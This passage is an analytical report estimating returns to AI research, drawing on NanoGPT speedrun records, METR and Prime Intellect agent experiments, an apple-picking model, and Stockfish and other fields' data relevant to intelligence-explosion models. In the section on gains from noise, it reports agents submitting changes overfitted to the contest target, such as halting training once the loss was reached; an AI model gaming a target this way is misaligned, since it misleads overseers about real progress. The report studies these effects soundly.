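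METR instead looked only at the records after record 19. As training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, speed doubled, but the hours of work needed for a 1 per cent gain stayed roughly the same. A doubling of speed should multiply those hours by 2^β, so β is about 0. The two contributors also said that their gains had not begun to take more work.

The slope of 0.52 underestimates r because it leaves out other people's earlier work on the techniques in the early records. METR's calculation does not require an estimate of that work, but it uses only one of the five doublings of speed that contributors had achieved by April 2026.

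METR doesn't believe that β is zero. It finds it surprising that the hours needed per doubling were so stable, doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and expects the full curve to be closer to a power law. If β were zero, a team of fixed size would keep doubling the program's speed indefinitely, once every 1,100 hours of work or so. If AI systems also took over the work and λ were 1, each doubling would take half as long as the last, and all of them together would take only twice as long as the first.

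An infinite r is also less dramatic than it sounds, because β is the denominator of r. A β of 0.1 gives an r of 10, and a β of 0.5 gives an r of 2. When speed doubles, the hours of work needed for the same proportional gain rise by 7 per cent in the first case and 41 per cent in the second. A fairly small error in the hours can therefore move r from very high to moderately high, and a somewhat larger one can bring it down to the threshold.

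### Could the interviews have detected a rise?

If r were 1, the hours of work needed for a 1 per cent gain would have doubled as the record fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. The six records covered by the interviews span only part of that range, from 153.9 seconds to 109.2 in Brunborg's list. That is half a doubling in speed, so if r were 1, the hours needed would have risen by a factor of only 1.4 between the first record and the last. The hours per 1 per cent gain in the table range from 4 to 53, a factor of 14.

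The work needed for a 1 per cent gain in speed fell from 20 hours for the first three records to 13 for the last three. Fitting a line to the logarithms of hours per gain and speed gives a β of about −4.5, with a standard error of 3.4 and a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −14 to 5. A β of −14 would mean that ideas were getting much easier to find, while a β of 5 would give an r of 0.2. The interviews therefore provide a rough estimate of the hours needed for a gain, but almost no evidence of how that number changed.

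Asking about more records would have been of limited help. If the scatter stayed the same, an analyst would need about 80 records spread evenly over a full doubling of speed before a true β of 1 was two standard errors from zero, but contributors set only 51 records between three minutes and a minute and a half. The calculation also treats the reported hours as exact, although contributors were recalling them, in most cases after several months. Records 53 and 58 have the same estimate and range, probably because both contributors' answers amounted to "three or four days".

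### What the judge adds

The evidence that the hours of human work needed for a given speedup stayed flat therefore comes mainly from the judge's estimates. Multiplying those estimates by 1.58 doesn't strengthen this evidence, because it raises the hours for every record by the same proportion and leaves the trend unchanged.

METR found almost no relation between the hours the judge estimated for a record and the record's place in the sequence. After correction, the average is about 20 hours per record both before and after record 19, so the spending curve is close to the number of records multiplied by $3,000. The price jumped from $200 to $2,500 at record 19 almost entirely because the records got smaller, and it then stayed flat because they stayed the same size. The judge's estimates add to the record count only the claim that late records took no more work than earlier ones.

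The doubling in speed can be split at about 128 seconds into two halves of almost the same size. In Brunborg's list, 29 records cut the time from 180.8 seconds to 127.7, or by 29 per cent, and another 22 cut it to 89.8, or by 30 per cent. If every record took the same number of hours, the second half took a quarter fewer hours than the first. For r to be 1, the second half would have to take 1.4 times as many hours as the first, and its average record 1.9 times as many as the average record in the first half. For r to be 0.5, its average record would have to take 2.6 times as many.

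The judge could have missed an increase of 1.9 times. Its estimates were based on what contributors submitted, and a successful patch would look much the same even if they were trying twice as many ideas for each one that worked. Its estimates also match the contributors' own only weakly. The examples in its prompt ranged from half an hour to "35 hours or more", which probably made very high estimates less likely for any record.

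On the other hand, the prompt pushed the judge towards finding a rise by stating that the program grows more complex during the contest and that later versions take longer to understand and change safely. The judge still found no trend. The interviews are inconclusive. The four records from the first half took 21.5 hours on average and the two from the second half took 28, but without record 43, which took 5 hours, the first-half average rises to 27.

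If r were 0.5 over this stretch, a record would have taken two or three times as long as it had a few months earlier, and contributors would probably have noticed. The hours are therefore hard to reconcile with an r of 0.5, but they fit an r of 1 about as well as an infinite one.

### Borrowed ideas and invented ones

METR also sorted the judge's estimates by where each idea came from. Imported ideas took about two hours of work for each 1 per cent gain, and invented ones took about eight times as long. That work cost about $300 and $2,400 respectively, close to the costs before and after record 19. A switch from importing ideas to inventing them could therefore explain the rise, without either activity having become harder.

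Part of the eightfold gap, however, comes from how METR prompted the judge model. METR gave it each record's classification and told it that inventions need more exploration than imports, so it would have assigned more hours to inventions even without evidence in the code that they took longer.

The interviews show no such gap. Records 38, 43 and 46 drew on outside papers, and together they took 61 hours for gains of 3.6 per cent, or 17 hours per 1 per cent. The other three took 81 hours for 6.2 per cent, or 13 hours per 1 per cent. By the second half of 2025, at least in this tiny sample, borrowed ideas took no less work than new ones for the same gain. Fitting a published method into a program that others had already tuned took a lot of work. The contributor behind record 38 spent most of two days on tuning that gave no benefit before he stumbled on a learning-rate change that helped.

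The imports that took little work were mostly early ones. Inventions made up only a third of the late records, so a shift from importing to inventing can't by itself explain a twelvefold rise in the human work required. Imports must also have started to take much more work. If that happened because contributors had used up the best ones, it isn't the kind of rise in difficulty that β describes.

Counting the outside research could remove the jump in price at record 19. Adding about 4,100 hours to the first 19 records, or two years of one person's full-time work, would raise the early price from $200 to $2,500. Rotary embeddings, FlexAttention and the other techniques almost certainly took longer than that to develop. But their inventors were working for the whole field, and there is no agreed way to decide how many of their hours to assign to a small contest that used the results later. Assigning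 two person-years would make the price flat as training time fell from 45 minutes to 81 seconds, and assigning more would make the price fall.

An analyst who does this for the early records would have to do it for the late ones too. The change to Muon in record 38 comes from a paper on a method called Polar Express, and the 16 hours don't include any of its authors' time. Contributors also borrow from each other. Backout, which saved about two seconds, lets the model subtract its earlier layers' contribution just before making a prediction. Dial writes in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* that the core of Backout came from Sebastian Müller, so a tally of Dial's own hours would leave out whatever time Müller put in.

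### Thinking time and failed contestants

One of the interviewed contributors, who set 18 records, told METR that he had also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking about the speedrun and chatting with others about it. That is more than sixty working days, though the main text of the study describes it as several days. It averages 28 hours for each of his records, more than the average of 24 hours spent on the six records covered in the interviews. If other contributors spent their time similarly, a 1 per cent gain takes about 35 hours and costs a little over $5,000.

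It is debatable whether to count this time at a full researcher's wage, since some of it was presumably conversation he would have enjoyed anyway. Counting it raises the cost of every gain by about the same proportion and doesn't change β, as long as he did his thinking at a steady rate. β would change if he had done most of it late, when obvious ideas were running out, but the interview notes don't break it down by date.

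People who tried and never set a record are a bigger unknown. The 38 contributors all set at least one record, and ten of them account for 90 per cent of the total speedup. METR finds some reassurance in this concentration because it suggests that there aren't many other people whose time should count. But a contest with hundreds of unsuccessful entrants could show the same concentration among its record-setters. The two people interviewed are also among the most successful, so they probably needed fewer hours per gain than most.

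For β, the number of unsuccessful hours matters less than whether it grew. Suppose that people who never set a record put in one hour for every hour METR counted when the record stood at three minutes, and three by the time it reached a minute and a half. The total hours needed for a 1 per cent gain would then have doubled while the measured hours stayed flat. Such growth is plausible because the contest was becoming better known. But some of the extra hours would have duplicated other people's work, which the standard equation treats as a low λ rather than a high β.

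### Whether an hour stayed the same

The equation assumes that an hour of effort late in the contest is worth the same as an hour early on. The two contributors instead described two changes that offset each other. Their tools and intuitions had improved, and one had built his own platform for running experiments quickly, but the remaining ideas were fewer and harder to find. Neither felt that finding improvements had got quicker with experience.

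If that is accurate, the problems got harder even though the hours of work per 1 per cent gain stayed flat. A contributor who is twice as productive as he was a year earlier and still needs 16 hours for a 1 per cent gain is solving problems that would have taken him 32 hours then. Growing experience happened to offset growing difficulty over this doubling, but there is no particular reason to expect the same over the next, because people learn fastest when they are new to something.

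Better AI tools may have had the same effect. METR cites self-reported estimates that AI makes researchers about two to four times as productive, and notes that the sources of both figures urge caution. It also cites evidence that people working with AI can do worse than people working alone. But if AI help doubled what contributors got done in an hour between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, we would expect the human hours needed for a given speedup to stay flat, as they did, with a β of 1.

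### If late hours are too low

These omissions would hide diminishing returns only if the estimate misses a larger share of the work at the end of the stretch than at the beginning. If it misses half of the hours throughout, a 1 per cent gain costs $5,000 instead of $2,500, but β is still zero. The table shows what happens if the estimated hours are right when the record is three minutes, the measured price is flat, and the shortfall grows steadily until the record reaches a minute and a half.

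| Share of the work counted at 1.5 minutes | True rise in price over the doubling | β | r, if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | none | 0 | no limit |
| 71% | 1.4-fold | 0.5 | 2 |
| 50% | 2-fold | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 4-fold | 2 | 0.5 |

Missing half of the late hours is therefore enough to lower r from infinity to the threshold. In general, β rises by 1 for each factor of two by which the late count falls short of the early one.

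The result is worse if the undercount begins all at once. Suppose the count is right down to 128 seconds but misses half of the work in every record after that. The second half of the stretch then takes twice as much work as the first on average. The midpoints of the two halves are only half a doubling apart, so β is 2 and r is 0.5. If work is measured by record counts instead, the second half takes a quarter less work than the first before the correction, and the same correction gives a β of 1.2 and an r of about 0.8.

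METR's own data are easily consistent with a twofold error. The judge's estimate for record 46 was too low by a factor of nearly six, and the upper end of the confidence interval for the correction factor is 2.4 times the lower end. The judge's errors are large enough that growth in them over time could go unnoticed, but the study doesn't show that they grew.

### The price after April 2026

Later records allow a rough check of METR's doubt about a wider range. In Brunborg's list, the nine records from April to September 2026 made training faster by an average of 2 per cent each, compared with 1.3 per cent for the records between 19 and 82. If each record took 20 hours, the work needed for a 1 per cent gain would have fallen to about 10 hours. But nobody has estimated how many hours these nine records took, and the largest of them combined several changes.

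The two autumn records fit a constant price even less well. At $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain, the September record should have taken 840 hours of work and cost about $130,000. The run with n-gram hints should have taken 2,850 hours, nearly a year and a half of full-time work for one person, and cost about $450,000. METR had warned that returns are much harder to price when progress comes in irregular jumps, and in July it judged that the speedrun's progress had been fairly regular over the previous year.

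If the hinted run took 500 hours, for example, each 1 per cent gain cost about $420. That is a sixth of the cost of the late gains and not far above the cost of the early imports in 2024, when contributors were also bringing in methods that others had already worked out.

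## Agents run from a fixed starting point

An AI agent is a language model that writes code, runs it and decides what to try next without help. Nobody logged the hours people spent on the speedrun, but an experimenter who runs an agent on it can choose the starting program, record every dollar spent, keep the failed attempts and repeat the run from the same point. This makes agent runs the nearest thing to a controlled experiment on returns to research. Published AI records lack these advantages. *Aster* (2026), for example, describes an agent that took 1.6 seconds off the record, by the paper's own timing, in eight iterations, but nobody knows how many other agents tried and failed.

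In most of the long runs, gains came quickly at first and then slowed. The slowdown is too sharp for growing difficulty alone to explain, and most of it probably comes from the agents' limits.

### METR's runs from record 78

In its July study, METR gave six models one run each. Every agent started from record 78, at 85.56 seconds, and could spend up to $10,000 over five days on GPU time and model fees combined. Each had 32 H100 GPUs and could test any number of versions of the program. Agents often stop before they have tried very hard, so METR's software prompted them to continue. METR then re-ran every version that seemed to be an improvement at least 40 times.

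GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, the oldest models, made no progress that held up in the re-runs. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5 per cent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent, roughly what one or two human records contribute. For the newer models, each doubling of spending added about the same further gain, into the thousands of dollars.

To compare agents with people, METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which its improvement equals what humans would achieve for the same money. The agent is better value than people only below that budget. If human labour costs $2,500 per 1 per cent gain, the horizons ranged from $0 for the two oldest models to $3,300 for Opus 4.8. At METR's wage of $150 an hour, that pays for 22 hours of work, so the best agent's improvement equalled about three days of a contributor's work. METR concludes that autonomous agents had so far made little difference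 to progress on NanoGPT.

The horizon depends heavily on the human price, so METR recalculated it using a lower and a higher price. Each gain in the table is the horizon divided by the price used.

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: gain at that point | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: gain at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
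| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

If people can find a 1 per cent gain for $1,000, the agents are better value only for the first hundred dollars or so of spending. If the same gain costs people $10,000, Opus 4.8 is still better value when its budget runs out. Counting the time contributors spent thinking and chatting, the gain costs people about $5,000, which would make the horizon for Opus 4.8 about $7,000.

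The table also gives three points on each agent's own curve. Opus 4.8 gained about 1.3 per cent for its first $3,300 and only another 0.1 for the rest of its budget. If the logarithmic pattern had continued, the rest would have brought about 0.4. (The $14,400 horizon is above the spending limit, so METR presumably assumed that the gain stayed level after the run.)

### The apple-picking model

If an agent beats people at a budget of $1,000, one might expect ten such runs to give ten times the gain. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why they don't. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of the apples, but an agent can reach only the low ones. The share of apples left on the tree is

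h · e^(−a·x − b·y) + (1 − h) · e^(−b·y)

- h is the share of apples within the agent's reach.
- x is spending on the agent, and a is the rate at which that spending finds reachable apples.
- y is spending on people, and b is the rate at which that spending finds apples anywhere on the tree.

Spending more on the agent shrinks only the first term, so the agent's curve levels off however large the budget. A second run of the same agent searches for the same easy improvements, which the first run has already found.

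The points for Opus 4.8 fit this shape well. Suppose the improvements within its reach add up to 1.45 per cent, and it finds half of those remaining with each $1,000 it spends. The gain is then 0.12 per cent after $120, 1.30 per cent after $3,300 and 1.45 per cent in the end. Three points are a weak test of a curve with two adjustable numbers. On this curve, the first $4,000 would yield a gain of 1.36 per cent, and a second $4,000 less than 0.1 per cent. People would gain 1.6 per cent with each $4,000.

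In this model, an agent's work doesn't make the remaining work harder for people, who still find the same share of the remaining improvement per dollar. It therefore makes sense to spend on the agent first and switch to people once the next dollar would achieve more with them. On the Opus curve, the switch comes after about $1,330. By then the agent has gained 0.87 per cent, which would have cost about $2,180 in human labour, so using the agent has saved $850. METR calls this the cost saving and considers it closer to an agent's economic value than the horizon, which is almost four times as large.

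An agent that starts from a neglected program finds many easy improvements, while one that starts from a heavily optimised program finds few, especially if other agents have already worked on it. METR's starting program included at least one improvement by an AI system. Karpathy's autoresearch, an agent set-up released in March 2026, started from a language-model training program that he had tuned by hand. According to Cunningham and Shetty, it tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20, which together made training about 11 per cent faster. Autoresearch's larger gain may reflect an easier starting point more than a better agent.

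### Two weeks on the optimizer track

On the speedrun's optimizer track, which is scored by the number of training steps, contestants may change only the optimizer, the starting weights, the schedules and a few other settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment* reports that the standard Muon program took 3,500 steps and that the best public record before its agents began was 3,225.

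Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work on the speedrun in the spring by two agents, one running on GPT-5.5 and the other on Opus 4.7. Together they made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 H200 GPU-hours. By the end, Opus had cut the training run to 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 had cut it to 2,950, compared with a human record of 2,990.

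This result is a poor measure of what agents can do alone. Both agents could read contributors' latest submissions, and the human record overtook the agents during the experiment. Much of the best program was based on ideas from those submissions. Opus had stopped working, and it found one of these ideas, a variant of Muon called Contra-Muon, only because staff restarted it and it then checked the repository again. Staff intervened about a hundred times in all, mostly to check what the agents were doing. In one session Prime Intellect accepted only ideas that passed a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline.

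### What a week bought in August

In its next experiment, reported in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect cut off the agents' internet access. It made 153 runs with 18 models, all starting from a program that took 3,290 steps. Each agent had eight H200 GPUs and was told that a better method existed, but not what it was. The best claimed human record at the time was 2,600 steps.

Without the submissions, GPT-5.5 reached only 3,234 steps in about a day. Lack of access to other people's ideas probably explains a good part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because the spring experiment also lasted much longer and had staff who could step in.

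Claude Fable 5 did best, reaching 2,726 steps after 8.7 days. The table compares five models' progress on the first day with their progress afterwards, using Prime Intellect's results.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Days | Saved on day one | Saved per day afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 280 | 37 |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 245 | 66 |
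| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 165 | 75 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 110 | 81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 130 | 23 |

Fable 5 saved 280 steps on the first day, a cut of 8.5 per cent, and 284 over the next 7.7 days, a further cut of 9.4 per cent. A 1 per cent gain therefore took less than three hours on the first day and about nineteen hours on average after that. Fable 5 kept improving the program throughout, though. When single changes no longer helped, it began testing pairs of changes that made the program worse individually but worked well together. One late re-test of an old idea saved 31 steps.

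The comparison slightly exaggerates the slowdown because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued the one that was ahead after a day. Two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps at that point. If the differences follow a bell curve, the best of three runs is about 40 steps ahead of the average, so an average Fable 5 run may have saved about 240 steps on its first day.

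Opus 4.8 slowed down much less over its three days, but its first day was slow. On this track it cut the number of steps by 8 per cent, more than five times its gain in METR's runs, despite having a quarter as many GPUs and less time. The two gains aren't directly comparable, because one is measured in steps and the other in seconds, but the apple-picking model does predict a larger gain on a track where people and agents had done less work.

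All the models found similar improvements, and none invented a fundamentally new method. The stronger models experimented more carefully. They repeated tests with borderline results and retried failed ideas after the rest of the program had changed. They also removed parts that had stopped helping, which the spring agents had rarely done. Weaker models rejected whole families of ideas after a single run, or attributed a crash to an idea when their own code had caused it.

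### Agents against months of human work

Two benchmarks measure how much of the contestants' progress agents can recover. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) started agents from 19 different records and asked them to match the speedup achieved by the next record. Its 6,840 runs covered four models, several ways of organising the search and several kinds of hint, from pseudocode to a short paper about the improvement. Without hints, the agents recovered no more than 20 per cent of the human speedup.

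NanoGPT-Bench, from the AI company Intology, covers a longer period of human progress. Agents have about 2.7 days on eight H100s, without internet access, to recover five months of that progress. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the better of two models, with a score of 9.3 per cent.

Contributors set about 33 records in a typical five months between July 2025 and March 2026. METR estimates that each record took 20 hours of work, so 9.3 per cent of the five months' work may be about 60 hours, nearly three times the human work that Opus 4.8's horizon represents. This assumes that those months were typical and that progress was proportional to hours. An earlier starting point also leaves more records for a model to remember.

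Fable 5 closed 82 per cent of the gap between Prime Intellect's baseline and the human record, but this figure is not comparable with the 9.3 per cent. The optimizer track was much younger, the gap there came from fewer kinds of change, and Fable 5 had three times as much time. The newest models in these experiments date from August 2026, so the results are not a good guide to what later agents can do.

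### Remembered records

Language models learn from public text, which includes the speedrun's repository. METR first ran its agents from record 12, the five-minute program of November 2024, and found that they had probably seen the later records in training. Both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 could name later records when asked. During its run, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and began with value embeddings, the change introduced in record 14. GPT-5.5 never mentioned remembering anything, but several of its changes closely resembled those in later records.

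METR left these runs out of its results and moved the start to record 78. None of the models could name any later record, not even Opus 4.8, whose training data ran to May 2026. Memory is therefore an unlikely source of the 1 to 1.5 per cent gains, but it remains possible because GPT-5.5 had used familiar changes without describing them as familiar.

In August, Prime Intellect's agents had no internet access but could still use what they had learned in training. Models with later training data had seen more papers on optimizers, which may explain part of their lead. Memory could also explain part of the slowdown. An agent that remembers ten good changes can make them on the first day, but then it has to find new ones. An analyst would mistake the resulting slowdown for rising difficulty, as with human contestants who run through their stock of published ideas.

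A developer can also train a model on the contest itself. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) describes rewarding an agent for proposing changes that reach the target loss sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they do the same. An agent trained this way would get unusually good results at first, and its expenditure horizon would be a poor guide to its ability on a new problem. METR also notes an opposite effect. If the starting program already includes the trained agents' improvements, the next agent will have less to find.

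### Gains from noise and from fitting the target

Agents try many versions and keep the best score, so luck alone can look like progress. GPT-5.5 tested about 650 versions in METR's experiment. If none of them had been better than the original, the best would still have scored about three standard deviations above it. With a standard deviation of 0.3 per cent, for example, that would be a false gain of almost 1 per cent.

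Noise can also produce a plausible progress curve. The best of ten useless versions typically scores 1.5 standard deviations above the average, the best of a hundred 2.5 and the best of a thousand 3.2. An agent with no good ideas would therefore appear to improve steadily with each tenfold increase in spending, much as METR found with the newer models. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had curves like this, but the curves disappeared when METR re-ran their programs. The gains of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 remained after the same test, so noise is not a good explanation for them.

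Prime Intellect dealt with the problem by setting a stricter target. An agent had to train its program eight times, on random seeds it couldn't change, and reach an average loss below 3.27859 instead of 3.28. An agent would meet that target by luck alone about once in a thousand attempts. The main remaining uncertainty is how much runs of the same model vary. METR ran each model only once, so its error bands don't include this variation, and the order of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could easily be due to chance.

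Some of the agents' gains were real but useless outside the contest. One change stopped training as soon as the loss reached the target. Another stopped updating part of the network when the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. METR asked the speedrun's maintainer to review the agents' changes, and he rejected these two as too closely fitted to this target. He would have accepted about 70 per cent of the ideas, though he described most of them as "fiddling with knobs". His favourite was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 had found by measuring how long each part of a training step took.

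The acceptable changes made up about 60 per cent of the gain from Opus 4.8 and half of the gain from GPT-5.5. Counting only those changes, the gains were about 0.9 and 0.5 per cent, which people could have achieved for about $2,250 and $1,250.

### Wasteful set-ups

METR thinks its set-up was inefficient. The agents always had 32 GPUs available and ran many experiments they probably didn't need, which accounted for about 70 to 90 per cent of the cost in most runs. A better set-up might therefore give a much longer horizon.

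METR doubts that a cheaper set-up would raise Opus 4.8's horizon much. On the apple-picking curve, if the agent could find the same improvements for a fifth of the money, its horizon would rise only from about $3,250 to $3,600, because it would still run out of ideas at 1.45 per cent. The cost saving would rise much more, from about $850 to $2,600.

The choice of harness, the software through which a model works, also seems to matter little. *Prime Agent* (2026) found that its effect on final results on the optimizer track was small compared with the noise. Kimi K3 reached 2,930 steps with one harness and 2,974 with another, a difference no larger than one would expect between two runs with the same harness. But in the Prime Agent harness, which keeps a Python session open throughout the run, models more often tested an idea in a small simulation before using GPU time on it.

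A larger omission is that none of these experiments measures what a contributor and an agent could achieve together. Several of the people behind recent records worked with agents.

### One agent's curve and a whole field's returns

In the standard equation with λ = 1, a gain of 1.5 per cent raises the cost of a further 1 per cent by about 1.5 per cent if r is 1, and by about 3 per cent if r is 0.5. For Opus 4.8, that cost was more than twenty times as high over the rest of the budget as over the first $3,300. The agent had used up most of the ideas it could find. The growing difficulty that β describes can't have caused the increase, because the program had hardly changed.

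Treating Fable 5's longer curve as a measure of returns gives an equally strange answer. Fitting the equation to its results after one day and after 8.7 days gives an r of about 0.05 and an S0, the work behind the starting program, of only about five hours of the agent's time. With r that low, lowering the record on this track from 3,225 steps to 2,600 would have taken more than seventy times all the previous work, but people, some of them working with agents, did it in a few months.

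Newer models also replace older ones as a field progresses. Opus 5 did nearly as well in one day as Opus 4.8 did in three, and Kimi K3 got down to 2,930 steps, while the previous version, Kimi K2.7, stopped at 3,240. In the apple-picking model, each new generation brings a burst of progress that soon fades. Cunningham and Shetty expect total progress to look smoother, because companies release models often and human discoveries open up new improvements for agents to find. The field's progress over time then depends on how much further each generation can get, which can't be measured from a single run.

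Whether such progress could sustain itself depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the agents' current reach. In the model, the improvements that one generation of agents finds make the next generation more capable. Progress continues without human help only if each increase in reach lets the agents find enough new improvements to produce a larger increase next time. The speedrun runs can't test this because Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 came from Anthropic's work outside the contest, not from a faster NanoGPT program.

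The August runs give a rough lower limit for λ, the parallel exponent. If the best of three separate Fable 5 runs saved 280 steps in a day and the average run saved 240, tripling the number of agents raised the pace by 17 per cent, which makes λ about 0.14. This is a lower limit because the agents couldn't see each other's results and repeated a lot of work that a team would have shared.

To estimate β, an experimenter could run the same agent from an early record and a late one, and compare how much effort the first 1 per cent speed gain takes from each. METR has runs from record 12 and record 78, and the later program is 3.5 times as fast. If r were 1, the first 1 per cent should take about 3.5 times as much effort from the later start. But the agents remembered what people had done after record 12, so the gains from that start took too little effort, and a β calculated from the two sets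 of runs would be too high. The test would work better on a training program whose later improvements were not in any model's training data.

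## Estimates from other software, and how explosion models set the parameter

The chess engine Stockfish has a much better record of effort than the speedrun. Its developers test proposed changes on a shared platform called Fishtest, which publishes the number of tests completed each day, and they regularly measure how much stronger the program has become. Erdil and colleagues used these data to estimate r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This estimate is just below the threshold, and Epoch AI gives it more weight than those for any other kind of software.

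### From chess ratings to computing power

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. The difference between two ratings predicts the result, so a player who is 99 points ahead should score about 64 per cent. The growth equation needs a different measure, which is how many times less computing the engine requires to play equally well. Stockfish's developers had published figures on how many points the engine gains when it runs faster, and Erdil and colleagues used these to convert a gain of ΔE points into a multiple of efficiency:

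efficiency multiplied by exp(ΔE/143)

A gain of 99 points counts as a doubling, since exp(99/143) is about 2. This means the improved engine plays as well as the old version would on a machine twice as fast. A gain of 10 points counts as a 7 per cent increase.

The shape of the curve depends on the conversion, much as the speedrun's curve depends on whether gains are measured in seconds or as proportions. An engine that gains 50 points every year becomes 42 per cent more efficient every year, which is steady exponential growth. An analyst who put the rating itself into the equation would see the same progress as a shrinking percentage and conclude that returns were much lower. The formula also assumes that doubling the speed adds 99 points at every level of strength. If doubling adds fewer points to a strong engine than to a weak one, the formula understates the later gains, and the true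 r is higher.

### What the chess data show

The best fit has a β of 0.476 and a λ of 0.39. Each time Stockfish's efficiency doubled, progress from the same amount of testing slowed by 28 per cent. Doubling the number of tests raised the pace by only 31 per cent. The developers would have needed 2.3 times as many tests to keep the pace constant after each doubling of efficiency.

A standard error of 0.15 puts the 95 per cent range at about 0.5 to 1.1. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is roughly a one in eight chance that r is above 1. The data also give some evidence that testing has an effect, which Erdil and colleagues could not establish for the United States economy. A model in which effort has no effect fits the chess data significantly worse (p = 0.004). When they fitted both models to the first 80 per cent of the data, the model with effort gave the remaining 20 per cent about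 16 times the probability that the model without it did.

A simpler method is to divide Stockfish's efficiency growth, 55 per cent a year, by the growth in the number of tests, 23 per cent a year. This gives an r of 2.4, nearly three times the fitted value of 0.83. But the method is valid only once effort and efficiency have settled into steady exponential growth. With an r of 0.83, a 23 per cent annual rise in testing can sustain only about 19 per cent annual growth in efficiency. The rest must have come from a fast start or from sudden jumps, and it inflates the ratio. Kwa and the commenter who answered him used the same kind of ratio for the frontier AI companies, so their results could be wrong in the same way.

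Stockfish had its own sudden jump in 2020, when developers added NNUE, a small neural network that evaluates positions. Ordinary random variation could not have produced it, so Erdil and colleagues used a statistical model that allows occasional very large gains. Even then, simulated histories rarely contained a jump like the real one. The researchers also made sure that the jump fell within the 80 per cent of the data used for fitting, because otherwise the comparison between models would have depended mainly on which one allowed more for large, unexpected changes.

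### Four fields with one growth rate each

Erdil and colleagues also estimated r for four fields that had no log like Fishtest's. For each field, they had a single average rate of improvement over several years, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing papers on the subject.

| Field | What improved | Doubling time | Median r | 90% interval | Simple ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
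| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | Computing needed for training | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | Amount of experience needed | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | Running time | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | Running time | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. SAT solvers check whether a logical formula can be made true, and linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, under linear constraints.

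A single growth rate cannot determine the equation's parameters. Erdil and colleagues therefore started with a very wide range for r, with a median of 1 and a 90 per cent interval from 0.03 to 37.5, and narrowed it to the values that could plausibly have produced the observed growth. The results stay close to the simple ratio, except where the starting median pulls them towards 1. For Stockfish, that ratio was almost three times too high. There is no particular reason to expect the same error elsewhere, but if it applied to all four fields, only SAT solvers would remain above the threshold.

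The SAT figure has the weakest source, a statement in a paper on the subject that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. Erdil and colleagues combined this with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and took two years as the doubling time for algorithms too.

A field can have a high r without fast progress. Computer vision improved about eight times as fast as linear programming, but by the simple ratio their returns are nearly equal, because the number of authors grew by almost 90 per cent a year in computer vision and by 7 or 8 per cent in linear programming. Because r depends on growth in researchers, the estimates are also sensitive to how an analyst defines a field. A narrow definition of a new field usually gives much faster growth in researchers than a broad one, and therefore a lower r.

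The estimates also use different measures of progress. In an explosion, what matters is how many AI researchers the same chips can run. Running time is the closest measure of this, but the two fields that use it have little to do with machine learning. The estimates for computer vision and reinforcement learning are based on how much computing or experience a program needs for training. Still, software seems to have higher returns than research in general. Erdil and colleagues estimate about 0.25 for the whole United States economy, and an earlier study they re-examined found 0.32.

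### Language models

In November 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, applied the same method to language models, again measuring effort by published papers. Their central estimate was above 1 and higher than those for computer vision and reinforcement learning, with a wide margin of error. Papers are a poor measure here because ideas move between fields. For example, language models depend on residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and which came in large part from work in computer vision.

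They then replaced papers with OpenAI's own staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. If growth is steady,

r = g_A / (ε · g_K + (1 − ε) · g_L)

Here g_A, g_K and g_L are the growth rates of software efficiency, computing power and staff, and ε is the weight given to computing power. Ho and Whitfill set ε to 0.67, based on computing power's estimated share of research spending. Their growth rates for staff and computing power match those of the commenter who answered Kwa. Combined with a threefold yearly rise in efficiency, these rates give an r of 0.96. Ho and Whitfill think that adjusting for a chip supply that stops growing would divide this figure by three.

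Raising the weight ε from 0.59 to 0.75, the range they consider plausible, lowers r only from 0.99 to 0.93. The rate of software progress matters far more, as in the dispute over Kwa's figures. Writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, Ho estimated it at about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. With those rates, the formula gives an r of 2.0, with a range from 0.6 to 3.4.

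Ho and Whitfill suspect that leaving out university research makes the estimate of r too low. The estimate is a ratio of growth rates, so the omission matters only if university research grew at a different rate from OpenAI's. University researchers and their computing power probably grew more slowly, so including them would reduce the growth in effort and raise r. Getting ideas for free does make a company appear more productive than it is, but the amount of outside research doesn't affect a ratio of growth rates.

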